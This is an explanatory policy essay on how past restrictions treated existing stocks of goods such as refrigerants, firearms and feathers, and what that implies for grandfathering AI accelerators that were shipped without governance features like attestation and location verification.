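# Grandfathered legacy stocks: how past technology controls treated what already existed, and what that implies for AI accelerators already shipped

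## What a legacy stock is and how a rule can treat it

When a government restricts a technology, people usually own some of it already, sellers have more in warehouses, and factories may have orders half finished. Legislators have to decide how to treat these existing items. Governments have faced that decision with refrigerants, machine guns, ivory, nuclear material and computers, and they now face it with AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Chipmakers sold millions of accelerators before any rule required a chip to have a way of showing where it is or what it is doing. If a government requires this of new chips, what should it do about the ones already in data centres, and what do earlier restrictions suggest will happen to them?

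### Accelerators and governance features

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models, mostly large numbers of multiplications and additions, far faster than a computer's general-purpose processor. The largest seller is the American company Nvidia, which calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units). Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the later Blackwell generation, excluding China, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip sales from company accounts and press reports. A July 2026 New York Times article, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly* (2026), used Epoch AI's figures to put the number of AI chips in the world's data centres at about 20 million.

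A governance feature is a function in a chip or its software that lets someone verify or limit where or how the chip runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several: reports on the work a chip has done, checks on how many chips an owner has joined together, location verification, and licences that a chip needs in order to run. Some of these only supply information, but under a licensing scheme the chip slows down or switches off once it has done the amount of work its licence allows.

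Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a simple version. A server in a known place sends the chip a short message, a "ping", and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A quick reply to a server in Frankfurt therefore shows that the chip is not in China, without revealing its exact location. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the chip may be far away or may just have a congested connection.

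A smuggler could defeat the timing check by leaving another computer in Frankfurt to answer for a chip that has gone elsewhere. Attestation is meant to prevent this by having a device prove cryptographically its identity and the firmware it runs (firmware is the low-level software that controls the chip). In the monitoring service that Nvidia offers to owners of its data-centre GPUs, a program on the server collects measurements of the GPU's state, and a certificate on the device signs them. A remote Nvidia service compares them with the values that authentic firmware should produce and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. It does not show where the chip is unless it is combined with a timed reply, which the chip must sign with a key that never leaves it. How well this would hold against a determined owner is uncertain. CNAS notes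 that makers of commercial security features do not usually design them to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

Engineers can sometimes add governance features to existing products, unlike most of what earlier regulators wanted in new ones. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some mechanisms may need only a firmware or driver update that uses the chip's existing security functions, with no change to its design. But an update can only build on what the chip has, and Nvidia's monitoring service supports attestation on only two of the three GPU generations it covers.

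### Legacy stock, cut-off date and grandfathering

A legacy stock is all the items of a restricted kind that existed, or were already in someone's hands, when the restriction took effect. The installed base, by contrast, is all the units of a technology in use at a given time, so it includes new items that comply with the rule and excludes old ones in storage. The cut-off date separates the items that the new rule covers from those it spares. Grandfathering means letting items or owners that predate a rule continue under the old terms, fully or with conditions, for reasons of fairness, cost or politics.

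A cut-off needs an event as well as a date. Suppose the cut-off is 1 January 2027, and an accelerator made in 2025 is stored in a warehouse until it is exported to a foreign buyer in mid-2027. The chip belongs to the legacy stock if the cut-off applies to the date of manufacture, but it counts as new and must comply if the cut-off applies to the date of export. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders had cleared for the annual defence bill in early December 2026, would apply to advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The choice of event also determines what evidence an inspector needs. A maker's records can show when a chip left the factory, but proof of when someone first owned an item may depend on a receipt or the owner's word.

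Legislators have five broad treatments to choose from:

- They can spare the old items and keep no track of them. The US ban on assault weapons of 1994 let owners keep and sell the weapons and magazines they already had, and Congress created no register of them.
- They can spare the items but register them. Americans may still own a machine gun that someone lawfully registered before the cut-off in May 1986, but private owners cannot add newer guns to the list, which makes it a closed register.
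- They can spare the items but restrict transfer or supplies. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer, people kept their old refrigerators and air conditioners while governments cut production of the refrigerant inside them.
- They can spare the items until a fixed date. The European Union let technicians refill old cooling equipment with recycled HCFCs, a family of ozone-depleting refrigerants, until the end of 2014.
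- They can require surrender, with or without payment. Australia paid owners for the semi-automatic rifles and shotguns that it banned after 1996. The United States paid nothing for bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, when it ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in by March 2019 (the Supreme Court struck that rule down in 2024).

Governments often combine these approaches. For instance, they may pair a register with limits on sale, or a ban on new production with a servicing exemption, which lets suppliers keep providing the parts, materials or repairs that older equipment needs.

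The treatments differ most in their upfront cost and in how much officials know afterwards. Exempting all existing items without tracking them costs almost nothing at first, but it leaves no count to check later claims against. A register provides a count, but only of what owners declare. Surrender removes items fastest. It is a buyback if the state pays, and a compulsory one if keeping the items becomes an offence. Paying owners can be a serious obstacle when the goods are expensive. By Huang's account, which Epoch AI treats as a round number, Nvidia received about $100 billion for its 4 million Hopper GPUs, or about $25,000 each. Buying back that one generation at half the original price would cost about $50 billion.

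It may be possible to update accelerators already in use, unlike machine guns or tusks, and this allows a variant of the fixed date. A government could let old chips run as they are until a given day and require owners to install a governance feature by then. The updated chips would stay in use but no longer be part of the legacy stock.

### Four quantities

How much a legacy stock weakens a restriction depends first on how many items are in it and how that number changes. Four quantities describe this in every case, from refrigerants to computers.

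The first is the size of the stock at the cut-off, which is often a guess because nobody had to count before the rule existed. For accelerators, the best public figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips delivered, whether or not the buyers have switched them on. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. A bare count can also mislead, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts its counts into "H100-equivalents" by multiplying the number of chips by the ratio of the chip's peak 8-bit performance to that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

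Additions before the cut-off form part of that starting number, but they need separate attention because the restriction itself causes them. Months or years may pass between the first sign of a restriction and the day it takes effect, and buyers and makers can use the time for extra purchases and production. The items in this stockpiling surge are normally as lawful as any others. Analysts usually measure a surge by comparing sales in the interval with the earlier trend, which works badly when sales are already growing fast. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, purchases would about double over the nine months before a cut-off even without stockpiling.

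A legacy stock can still grow after the cut-off through passing off, which means selling or declaring a newly made item as one that predates the rule. A seller might stamp a false date on the item or reuse the serial number of a scrapped unit. Unlike ordinary smugglers, who try to hide their goods, someone passing off an item can show it openly, with papers, and claim that the grandfathering clause covers it.

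The last quantity is the rate of loss, the share of the stock that disappears each year because items wear out, break, are scrapped, or pass to the state. Sales figures do not measure it. Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract retired chips in its database, and it thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

Suppose a country bans a device but exempts the 1,000 that people own on the cut-off date. Each year, 5% of the stock wears out, and dealers pass off 80 new devices as old ones. The new devices wear out at the same rate as the rest. Each year's stock is therefore 95% of the previous year's, plus 80.

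| Years after the cut-off | Genuine old devices | Devices passed off as old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 80 | 1,030 |
| 5 | 774 | 362 | 1,136 |
| 10 | 599 | 642 | 1,241 |
| 15 | 463 | 859 | 1,322 |

The legacy stock grows every year, although the records show no violation of the ban. No dealer reports selling a new device, and every device in circulation has documents dating it to before the ban. By the tenth year, more than half the stock is new devices with false documents. Growth stops only as the total nears 1,600, where the 5% annual loss removes as many devices as dealers add, 80 a year. If dealers had passed off 50 new devices a year as old, the stock would have stayed at 1,000.

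A stockpiling surge of 300 devices would raise the starting number to 1,300 and the tenth-year total to about 1,420, but would not change the ceiling of 1,600. A faster rate of loss has a much larger effect. If the devices wore out at 25% a year, the same 80 false ones would not replace all the losses, and the stock would shrink from 1,000 to about 360 in ten years.

The totals would reveal the fraud after a single year, but only to an official who knew that the country started with 1,000 devices. Without that number, a count of 1,241 in the tenth year looks like proof that the first estimate was too low. A closed register helps, but dealers could still give a new device the entry of an old one whose loss nobody had reported. The stock would then stay near 1,000 when it should have fallen to 599.

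### How far the cases compare

The earlier regimes are similar enough to one another, and to the accelerator case, for the four quantities to mean the same thing in each. All of them cover physical goods, and where old goods keep privileges that new ones lack, an old item can be worth more than an identical new one. That price difference makes it profitable to pass off new items as old. The cases differ in the purpose of the rule, how easy the items are to count, and how much the items depend on supplies.

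How large a remainder a government can tolerate depends on the rule's purpose. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total quantity of gas that escapes, so a few thousand forgotten refrigerators hardly matter. With nuclear material, an unlisted remainder large enough for one bomb could defeat the controls. Accelerators could resemble either case, depending on what the rule is meant to prevent. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses for training, so a rule aimed at frontier training could tolerate a scattering of old chips. A rule against smaller-scale misuse could tolerate far fewer. Refrigerant does not become more harmful per kilogram over time, but CNAS observes that better chips and algorithms reduce the amount of hardware a developer needs to reach a given dangerous capability, so the tolerable remainder of accelerators shrinks.

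Accelerators should be easier to count than most of the older goods, because each is a distinct object and large numbers of them sit together in data centres. Ivory carvings bear no date, and refrigerant can be mixed or decanted. But CNAS wrote in December 2024 that neither exporters nor the US Department of Commerce had a reliable way to know who held the chips after export. It cites a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them on to China. An inspection shows only where a chip is on that day, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that its own tool for verifying identity and location covered over 100,000 GPUs in the field, a small fraction of the millions it has sold.

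A government keeps some control over grandfathered items that depend on continuing supplies or servicing. An old air conditioner that leaks needs more refrigerant, and a chipmaking machine needs spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, so officials can shorten the life of either by narrowing the servicing exemption. They can't do this with ivory, which needs no supplies or servicing. Accelerators seem to fall somewhere in between. They depend on electricity, cooling and working servers, and their owners want new drivers and security fixes from the maker, but a chip that never receives another update can keep running the software it has.

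## Why restrictions usually spare what people already own

Most restrictions on goods leave existing items alone, at least for a time. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005; later version published 2006) found exemptions for older units throughout American law, in rules on air and water pollution, workplace safety, consumer products and buildings. Stavins calls a rule "vintage-differentiated" when units that entered service later must meet stricter standards. Defenders say that exempting older units is fair to owners and cheaper than refitting old equipment. Rules with such exemptions are also easier to pass and, in some respects, easier to enforce.

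### Fairness and reliance

Someone who lawfully bought something, and paid a price based on using it for years, can reasonably complain if the state then forbids it. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1994, in a case about retroactive statutes, that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted". According to Hsu (2006), supporters of Congress's 1977 exemption for existing industrial plants argued that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment.

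Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, argues in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) that the argument from expectations is incomplete because it does not explain why owners expect the law to stay the same. If they expect it only because governments have usually exempted existing owners, the argument is circular. Shavell also doubts that discouraging investment is always bad. A factory that meets a pollution standard does not pay for the pollution it still emits, so more factories open than would be best for society. Some fear of stricter rules would bring the number closer to the best level.

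Exemptions can also be unfair to newcomers. A firm that opens a plant after the cut-off bears costs that its older competitor avoids. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that fairness does not justify exemptions without significant limits. Owners' reliance on the old rules seems to support a grace period better than a permanent exemption, because an owner who gets ten more years of use recovers much of the purchase price. Legislators often override such reliance where health is at stake. Shavell cites a 1977 Michigan case in which a court made owners of working septic tanks stop using them and pay to join a new sewer.

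### When changing old equipment costs more than it gains

Some economists have doubted that governments should protect owners from legal change at all. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Louis Kaplow, an economist and Harvard law professor, treats uncertainty about government action as similar in many respects to other kinds of uncertainty. Firms lose money when demand falls or a competitor invents something better, and governments normally leave markets to deal with those losses. Kaplow argues that relief from a new rule weakens the incentive to anticipate it.

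Suppose a firm can buy a machine for $1,000 that will earn it $1,500, but there is an even chance that evidence of serious harm will lead to a ban before the machine earns anything. If the ban would cover existing machines, the firm is equally likely to gain $500 or lose $1,000. Its expected loss is $250, so it does not buy. If the ban would exempt existing machines, the firm gains $500 either way, so it buys. If the ban then comes, the machine continues to do harm.

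Shavell views exemptions more favourably because he considers how much a change would achieve for someone who already has equipment. Suppose a factory has an old smoke scrubber, a device that removes pollutants from exhaust. Replacing it with a better one would cost the full price of the new scrubber but add only the improvement over the old one. A new factory, which has no scrubber, would get the whole benefit for the same price. It can therefore make sense to require the better scrubber in new factories and let existing factories keep their old ones.

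The condition for sparing the old equipment, in slightly simplified notation, is:

*c* + *t* − *s* − *m* ≥ (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *h*

*c* is the price of the new equipment, *t* is the cost of the changeover (such as removing the old device or halting production), *s* is the resale value of the old device, and *m* is the cost of maintaining the old device if it stays. The probability of an accident is *p*₁ with the old device and *p*₂ with the new one, and *h* is the harm an accident would do. The left side is the net cost of changing, and the right side is the expected harm that the change would prevent.

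In Shavell's example, the old device leaves a 7% risk of an accident. If the harm would be $700,000, the best new device costs $20,000 and cuts the risk to 5%. If the harm would be $900,000, it is worth buying a better device that costs $22,000 and cuts the risk to 4%.

| Situation | Net cost of changing | Expected harm prevented | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $700,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | Spare the old device |
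| Same, but the old device resells for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | Require the new one |
| Same, but the old device needs $9,000 of maintenance | $11,000 | $14,000 | Require the new one |
| Harm of $900,000 | $22,000 | $27,000 | Require the new one |
| Same, with $8,000 of changeover costs | $30,000 | $27,000 | Spare the old device |

The result changes if the owner had no safety device before. Suppose the owner then faced a 10% risk of causing $700,000 in harm. The new device would prevent $35,000 of expected harm for $20,000, so an exemption would make sense only if the changeover cost more than $15,000. Shavell points out that governments often grant exemptions in this situation, where no earlier standard applied. Accelerators sold before any rule on governance features are mostly in the same position. The economic case for sparing them therefore depends largely on the cost of the change.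 That cost could be small for a chip that needs only a firmware update, and close to the price of a new chip if the hardware lacks the necessary functions.

Kaplow's objection and Shavell's condition conflict less than they appear to. Shavell agrees that there should be no exemptions under strict liability, where owners pay for all the harm they cause, because they will replace their equipment whenever that is worthwhile. He defends exemptions from rules that prescribe a standard. A regulator who followed his condition would exempt only owners for whom a change would cost more than it gained, so the exemption would not block any worthwhile change. Shavell adds that anticipating future rules matters little in this setting, because regulators had prescribed the earlier equipment and the firm was not free to choose it.

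That last reply seems weak for rifles, ivory or accelerators. No regulator told people to buy them, and a buyer who expected a ban could wait or buy more. Shavell recognises a similar problem, that a firm might enter an activity early just to obtain exempt status, and concludes that governments should probably grant fewer exemptions than his basic model implies. The stockpiling surge is an example of this early entry, and a more generous exemption gives buyers a stronger reason to stockpile.

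Kaplow and Shavell also differ over insurance. Earlier writers in Kaplow's tradition thought that owners worried about new laws should insure privately. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, replied that such insurance is largely unavailable. A new law affects many owners at once, so an insurer could not cover their losses with premiums from everyone else. He sees this as a reason to weaken new standards somewhat, which is different from exempting old items altogether.

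Officials rarely have the information they need to apply the condition well. They may know the average cost of a changeover but not each owner's cost, so a general exemption will cover some owners who could have complied cheaply. An exemption that was efficient at the cut-off can also become wasteful later, because old equipment needs more maintenance as it ages and new equipment usually improves. Shavell thinks a permanent exemption does not make sense for power plants but does for a house that stands 30 feet from a road when a new rule requires 50, because moving a house never becomes cheap.

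### Politics and enforcement

Yet the US Clean Air Act of 1970 imposed its stricter standards on new power plants and exempted existing ones with no end date. When Shavell wrote in 2008, many plants from before 1970 were still running, and they caused most of the air pollution from electricity generation. Efficiency could explain why Congress exempted those plants at first, but not why the exemption lasted so long.

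Politics probably explains why restrictions usually spare what people already own. Existing owners know what a rule would cost them, so they can organise against it, while most future buyers do not yet know that they will want the restricted product. Stavins gives the example of California car owners, who in the 1960s successfully fought a proposal to make them add pollution controls to cars already on the road. Established firms may even welcome strict standards for new plants, since these raise the costs of would-be competitors. Environmental groups often support the same standards as a sign of progress. The law professor Richard Revesz said in a talk reported by Harvey (2016) that an exemption can turn opponents of a rule into supporters, or at least quieten them.

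An exemption creates a group with a reason to defend it. *Billboards and Big Utilities*, a 2003 Yale Law Journal article, describes two Senate bills of October 1998 that would have made exempt generating units meet the standards for new ones. One gave owners ten years to comply, but Congress passed neither. A legislature that wants an exemption to be temporary would do better to write the end date into the original rule than to rely on a later vote.

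Legislators also have reason to spare old items because a ban on owning them can be hard to enforce. Officials can easily find a power station, but nobody recorded who bought each rifle magazine, so a ban on keeping magazines would depend mostly on owners surrendering them voluntarily. It would also make offenders of people who had never heard of it. A ban on new production requires officials to watch only factories, importers and shops. Enforcement is less of a problem for accelerators in a large data centre than for chips in storage or held by a foreign buyer whom the exporter cannot trace.

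But exempting old items makes a ban harder to enforce, because an inspector who recognises a banned type of item must also find out how old it is. Shavell counts the work of establishing who qualifies among the disadvantages of grandfathering, and notes that applying one rule to everyone may sometimes be better.

### How exemptions keep old items in use

Exemptions also encourage owners to keep old items longer. When a rule makes new items more expensive or less useful, exempt items become more valuable and more worth repairing.

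In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht worked out how emission standards for new cars can keep older cars in use. According to Stavins, he started from the choice between repairing a car and scrapping it. An owner scraps a car when the repair costs more than the difference between its value in working order and its value as scrap. Suppose a broken car would be worth $1,500 after repair and $300 as scrap, and the repair costs $1,400. The repair would add only $1,200 of value, so the owner scraps the car. If emission standards raise the price of new cars, some buyers turn to used ones, and the value of the repaired car might rise to $1,800. The repair would then add $1,500, so the owner repairs the car, and it goes back on the road even though it pollutes more than a new one.

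Gruenspecht then estimated the size of this effect for the American standards that took effect with 1981 cars. He combined estimates of how buyers and owners respond to prices with an estimate of how much the standards added to the cost of a car. He found that the standards reduced new-car sales by between 2% and 5% over the first five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the new standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% below the level expected without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15% below it. Gruenspecht also calculated that paying $250 for each 15-year-old car scrapped would have produced lower emissions than the standards alone.

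These figures come from a model, but later work supports the mechanism. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated that a 1% rise in the value of used cars reduces scrapping by about 0.7%. When they added that response to a model of fuel economy standards, delayed scrapping eliminated between 13% and 16% of the expected fuel savings.

The effect should be larger for equipment that lasts longer than cars, such as power plants, which can run for decades. Under New Source Review, the American permit programme for new and substantially modified industrial plants, a new coal plant needed costly pollution controls that an existing one did not. Nash and Revesz argue that this advantage gives owners a reason to run exempt plants longer than they would with no environmental regulation at all. Letting owners modernise these plants without meeting the new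 standards strengthens that reason, because they can replace worn parts and keep the exemption.

Regulators tried to prevent this by ending the exemption of any plant that underwent a major modification, but owners could then avoid or postpone useful improvements to keep their exemption. From 2002 the Bush administration allowed more modifications. Nash and Revesz accept that this policy encouraged some desirable modernisation, but they argue that it discouraged other desirable changes, and they reject the claim that it helped the environment.

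*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), which Revesz co-wrote, used differences in state rules on sulphur dioxide to estimate that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points. If 5% of boilers would otherwise have retired each year, the exemption would reduce that rate to 2.6%, leaving about 59% of them after 20 years instead of about 36%.

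The evidence on pollution is less clear. A 1993 study that Stavins reviews found that environmental regulation had increased the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but it mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins suggests that older plants may not have been dirtier than newer ones in those years, because fuel efficiency had stopped improving. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, by the economists James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram, found that stricter enforcement of New Source Review reduced investment at exempt plants that risked losing their status, but found no discernible effect on emissions. It seems well established that exemptions slow replacement, but the harm this causes depends on how much worse the old equipment is than the new.

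For the same reason, Stavins expects the most trouble where equipment lasts a long time and newer versions are much cleaner. A complete ban on new items raises the price of old ones even more, because anyone who wants one has to find an old one.

### What the US government may forbid without paying

A government that doesn't exempt existing property from a restriction may have to compensate the owners. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, so American courts have to decide which restrictions amount to a taking. Australia's constitution also requires its federal government to pay on just terms for property it acquires.

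The leading case on goods that predate a restriction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). Traders in Native American artefacts challenged a ban on selling objects that contained feathers of eagles and other protected birds, even feathers obtained lawfully before the birds were protected. The Court upheld the ban. The traders had lost the most profitable use of their artefacts but could still keep them, and the Court held that neither a fall in value nor the loss of one of an owner's several rights is necessarily a taking.

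In the same judgment, Justice Brennan observed that nobody can reliably tell the age of a feather, so a seller could easily present a new one as old. Banning all sales removed the need to tell them apart. A Justice Department brief describes a later prosecution under the same laws, of someone who sold an undercover agent a dance shield with eight golden eagle feathers for $7,000 in 1999. The laws prohibit such sales no matter when the seller acquired the feathers, but people may still keep or transport feathers from before the cut-off.

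In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes movable goods, just as it must for land. To support prices, a federal programme had required raisin growers in some years to give the government part of their crop without payment, including 47% in the 2002–03 season. The Court ruled that this was a taking. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might have cost them just as much without being a taking. He wrote that owners should expect that new regulation may greatly reduce the value of their goods, but that they do not expect the government to take the goods away.

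Neither case settles whether the government must compensate owners when it bans possession of something but does not want it for itself. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation by owners of bump stocks. It reasoned that the law already banned possession of machine guns when they bought their bump stocks, and that their ownership had always been subject to a valid official interpretation of that law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that bump stocks are not machine guns, which removed the basis for this reasoning. But that ruling interpreted the statute and did not decide whether a ban on possession requires compensation.

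Courts have disagreed about whether state bans on large gun magazines amount to a taking of property. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim against New Jersey's ban, because owners could sell their magazines or keep them after altering them to hold no more than ten rounds. In California a district judge found in 2017 that a similar ban was probably a taking, and an appeals panel agreed the next year. A larger panel of the same court rejected that view in 2021, reasoning that the state acquired nothing and that owners had several ways to comply. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2022 and sent the case back because it had changed the test for gun laws under the Second Amendment.

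On these precedents, Congress could probably ban the sale of accelerators that lack a governance feature without compensating their owners, as long as the owners could keep using them. It would almost certainly have to compensate them if it took the chips for government use. A requirement to install a feature or stop using the chip would fall between these two cases. Owners would have a weak claim if they could comply with a firmware update, and a stronger one if their chips could not accept it. This is because American courts also consider the size of the financial loss and what the owner expected when investing, and a data centre full of unusable accelerators would be a much larger loss than a box of magazines.

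## Refrigerant for old equipment under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol let people keep the refrigerators and air conditioners they already owned, so the question of compensation did not arise. These owners still needed refrigerant as governments cut the supply of new gas, so the treaty let them use recycled gas. Smugglers exploited this by selling new gas as recycled.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used as refrigerants and aerosol propellants, and to blow the bubbles in plastic foam. They last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Clark and Newman, in *Unfinished Business* (2001), say that losing 1% of the ozone lets through 1.5% to 2% more of the harmful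 UV-B light.

Watching factories and ports was much easier for governments than enforcing a ban on the use of CFCs would have been. In a 2002 paper, Chatham House, a London research institute, counted only six developing countries that made CFCs. There were far more users. In January 1997 the Associated Press reported that an estimated 80 million American cars built before 1994 still had CFC air conditioning. A ban on use would also have been expensive for owners. Chatham House notes that substitutes often cost no more than CFCs, but that adapting or replacing a machine to use them could cost a lot.

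Industrialised countries had to cut their CFC consumption to 75% below the 1986 level in 1994 and end it by 1996. Developing countries did not have to freeze theirs until July 1999 or end it until 2010. The European Union ended most production in 1995 and the United States followed in 1996, though both let factories continue to make some CFCs for essential uses or for developing countries. So for about fifteen years, some countries lawfully made CFCs that others still needed but could no longer produce for themselves.

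### How the treaty counts a tonne of gas

The treaty limits "production" and "consumption", neither of which measures how much gas people use. *Article 1*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), defines production as the amount factories make, minus what approved processes destroy and what chemical plants use up as raw material. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A tonne therefore counts when a factory makes it or an importer brings it in, even if it sits in a tank for ten years. CFC inside a finished product, such as a refrigerator, does not count as a controlled substance.

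Under the current text, recycled gas does not count as production, although an older version of the article that UNEP also publishes lacks this provision. Recycled gas is excluded because it was already counted when it was new, and counting it again would discourage technicians from recovering it. Trade was more contentious, and the parties first agreed to count imports of used CFC in the same way as new CFC, then reversed this in November 1992. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/24*, imports and exports of used and recycled gas do not affect a country's consumption, as long as the country reports them.

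Suppose a rich country has stopped production, and its technicians put 1,000 tonnes of CFC into old equipment in a year:

| Source of the gas | Tonnes used | Tonnes counted as consumption that year |
|---|---|---|
| Stored before the phase-out | 500 | 0 |
| Recovered from scrapped equipment at home | 300 | 0 |
| Imported as recycled | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0 |

The country complies with its limit of zero. If the imported 200 tonnes are new, its true consumption is 200 tonnes, but its accounts still show zero. The exporting country's accounts are wrong too, because its factory's output counts as production but the country cannot subtract an export of "recycled" gas. On paper, it consumes 200 tonnes that have left the country. This overstatement did not matter much to a country whose limit was still high.

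This accounting created an exemption for servicing old equipment, and similar exemptions matter for chipmaking machines. Officials did not have to license the owners of old cars or register the cars, because the exemption applied to the gas. They did have to be able to tell which gas was old.

### New gas sold as recycled

CFC-12, the refrigerant in most older cars, has the same molecules whether it is new or used. Used gas picks up oil, moisture and other impurities, but technicians can remove them. The 1992 decision distinguishes recycling, which is basic cleaning such as filtering and drying, from reclamation, which can include distillation and restores the gas to a set standard. A sample's purity therefore doesn't establish whether it is new or used, because a very clean sample may be well reclaimed and a dirty one may be new gas that someone has contaminated.

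Dealers did contaminate new CFC to pass it off as recycled. In December 1995 a Spanish environmental group accused two firms of adding water vapour to new Russian CFC before selling it as recycled, according to Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes*. The fullest account of the trade comes from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group whose staff posed as buyers. In its *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a Chinese exporter says some clients asked for less pure gas so that it would pass as recycled and qualify for an import licence. Another company offered false recycling certificates. In 2003 a Singapore dealer said smugglers took new CFC to South Africa, put it briefly into refrigeration equipment in the mining industry, then removed it and sold it to the United States as recycled.

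Over three years, the German company Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons, related chemicals used to fight fires, from China. It told customs that a shipment was a legal substitute and told its customers that the gas was recycled material from German military stocks. CFC-12 cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in the EU as "recycled". A Belgian buyer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the contents tested. They contained no impurities, which was suspicious for gas supposedly recovered from old equipment. In 2001 Taifun's director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine of about €230,000.

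In the United States, the price gap was widened by a tax on CFCs that Congress had imposed in 1990 to speed the move to substitutes. The tax began at $1.37 a pound, reached $5.35 in 1995 and then rose by 45 cents a year. The Associated Press reported in January 1997 that CFCs sold for less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and for $13 to $20 on the American black market. The tax was $6.25 by then, which accounts for roughly a third to a little over half of that difference, and scarcity accounts for most of the rest. The EU had no comparable tax, so the Taifun case suggests that scarcity alone could make smuggling profitable.

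The United States exempted recycled CFC from tax only if it had been recovered inside the country. A false label could get foreign gas past the ban on importing new CFC, but the importer still owed tax. This may be one reason why smugglers to the United States also relied on diverting goods in transit. The Environmental Investigation Agency describes brokers who bought new CFC in Russia and brought it into Europe as recycled. In Britain they declared that it was going on to Latin America or the Caribbean, then shipped it through the United States and sold it there. The European Commission had licensed one British firm to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFC from Russia in 1995. It was implausible that so much was recycled, because Russia still made new CFC and nobody there had a reason to recover the old. The 2,000 tonnes was also twice what the Dehon Group, a large European dealer, thought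 all of Europe recycled that year.

American officials detected much of this traffic through Operation Cool Breeze, an investigation centred on Florida and the port of Miami. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes of the gas and filed papers that claimed it had been re-exported. The company's manager went to prison for five years.

### How much was smuggled

Nobody observed the total, so every figure is an estimate, and the methods vary greatly. The Dehon Group's is the easiest to check. It held about a third of the European market, so it could estimate total sales from its own. It then subtracted the known legal supplies, and took whatever remained to be smuggled. *Down To Earth* gives the results, in tonnes:

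| Europe | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 14,000 | 9,500 |
| Legal supply from storage | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Legal supply from recycling | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Remainder, taken to be smuggled | 8,000 | 6,500 |

On these figures, more than half of the CFC sold in Europe was illegal in both years. But the illegal amount is calculated by subtraction, so any error in the other numbers changes it. If Dehon's share of the market in 1995 had been 40% rather than a third, total sales would have been about 11,700 tonnes and the illegal part about 5,700. Dehon also competed with the smugglers, so it had good information and a reason to want the problem taken seriously. The Environmental Investigation Agency cites other industry analysts who put the European black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year.

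US authorities estimated that smugglers brought in between 7,500 and 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 over 1994 and 1995. Officials told the Associated Press that the figure for 1996 alone was 20 million pounds, or about 9,000 tonnes. By then they had confiscated a total of 1.5 million pounds, or about 680 tonnes, so seizures are a poor measure of the size of the trade.

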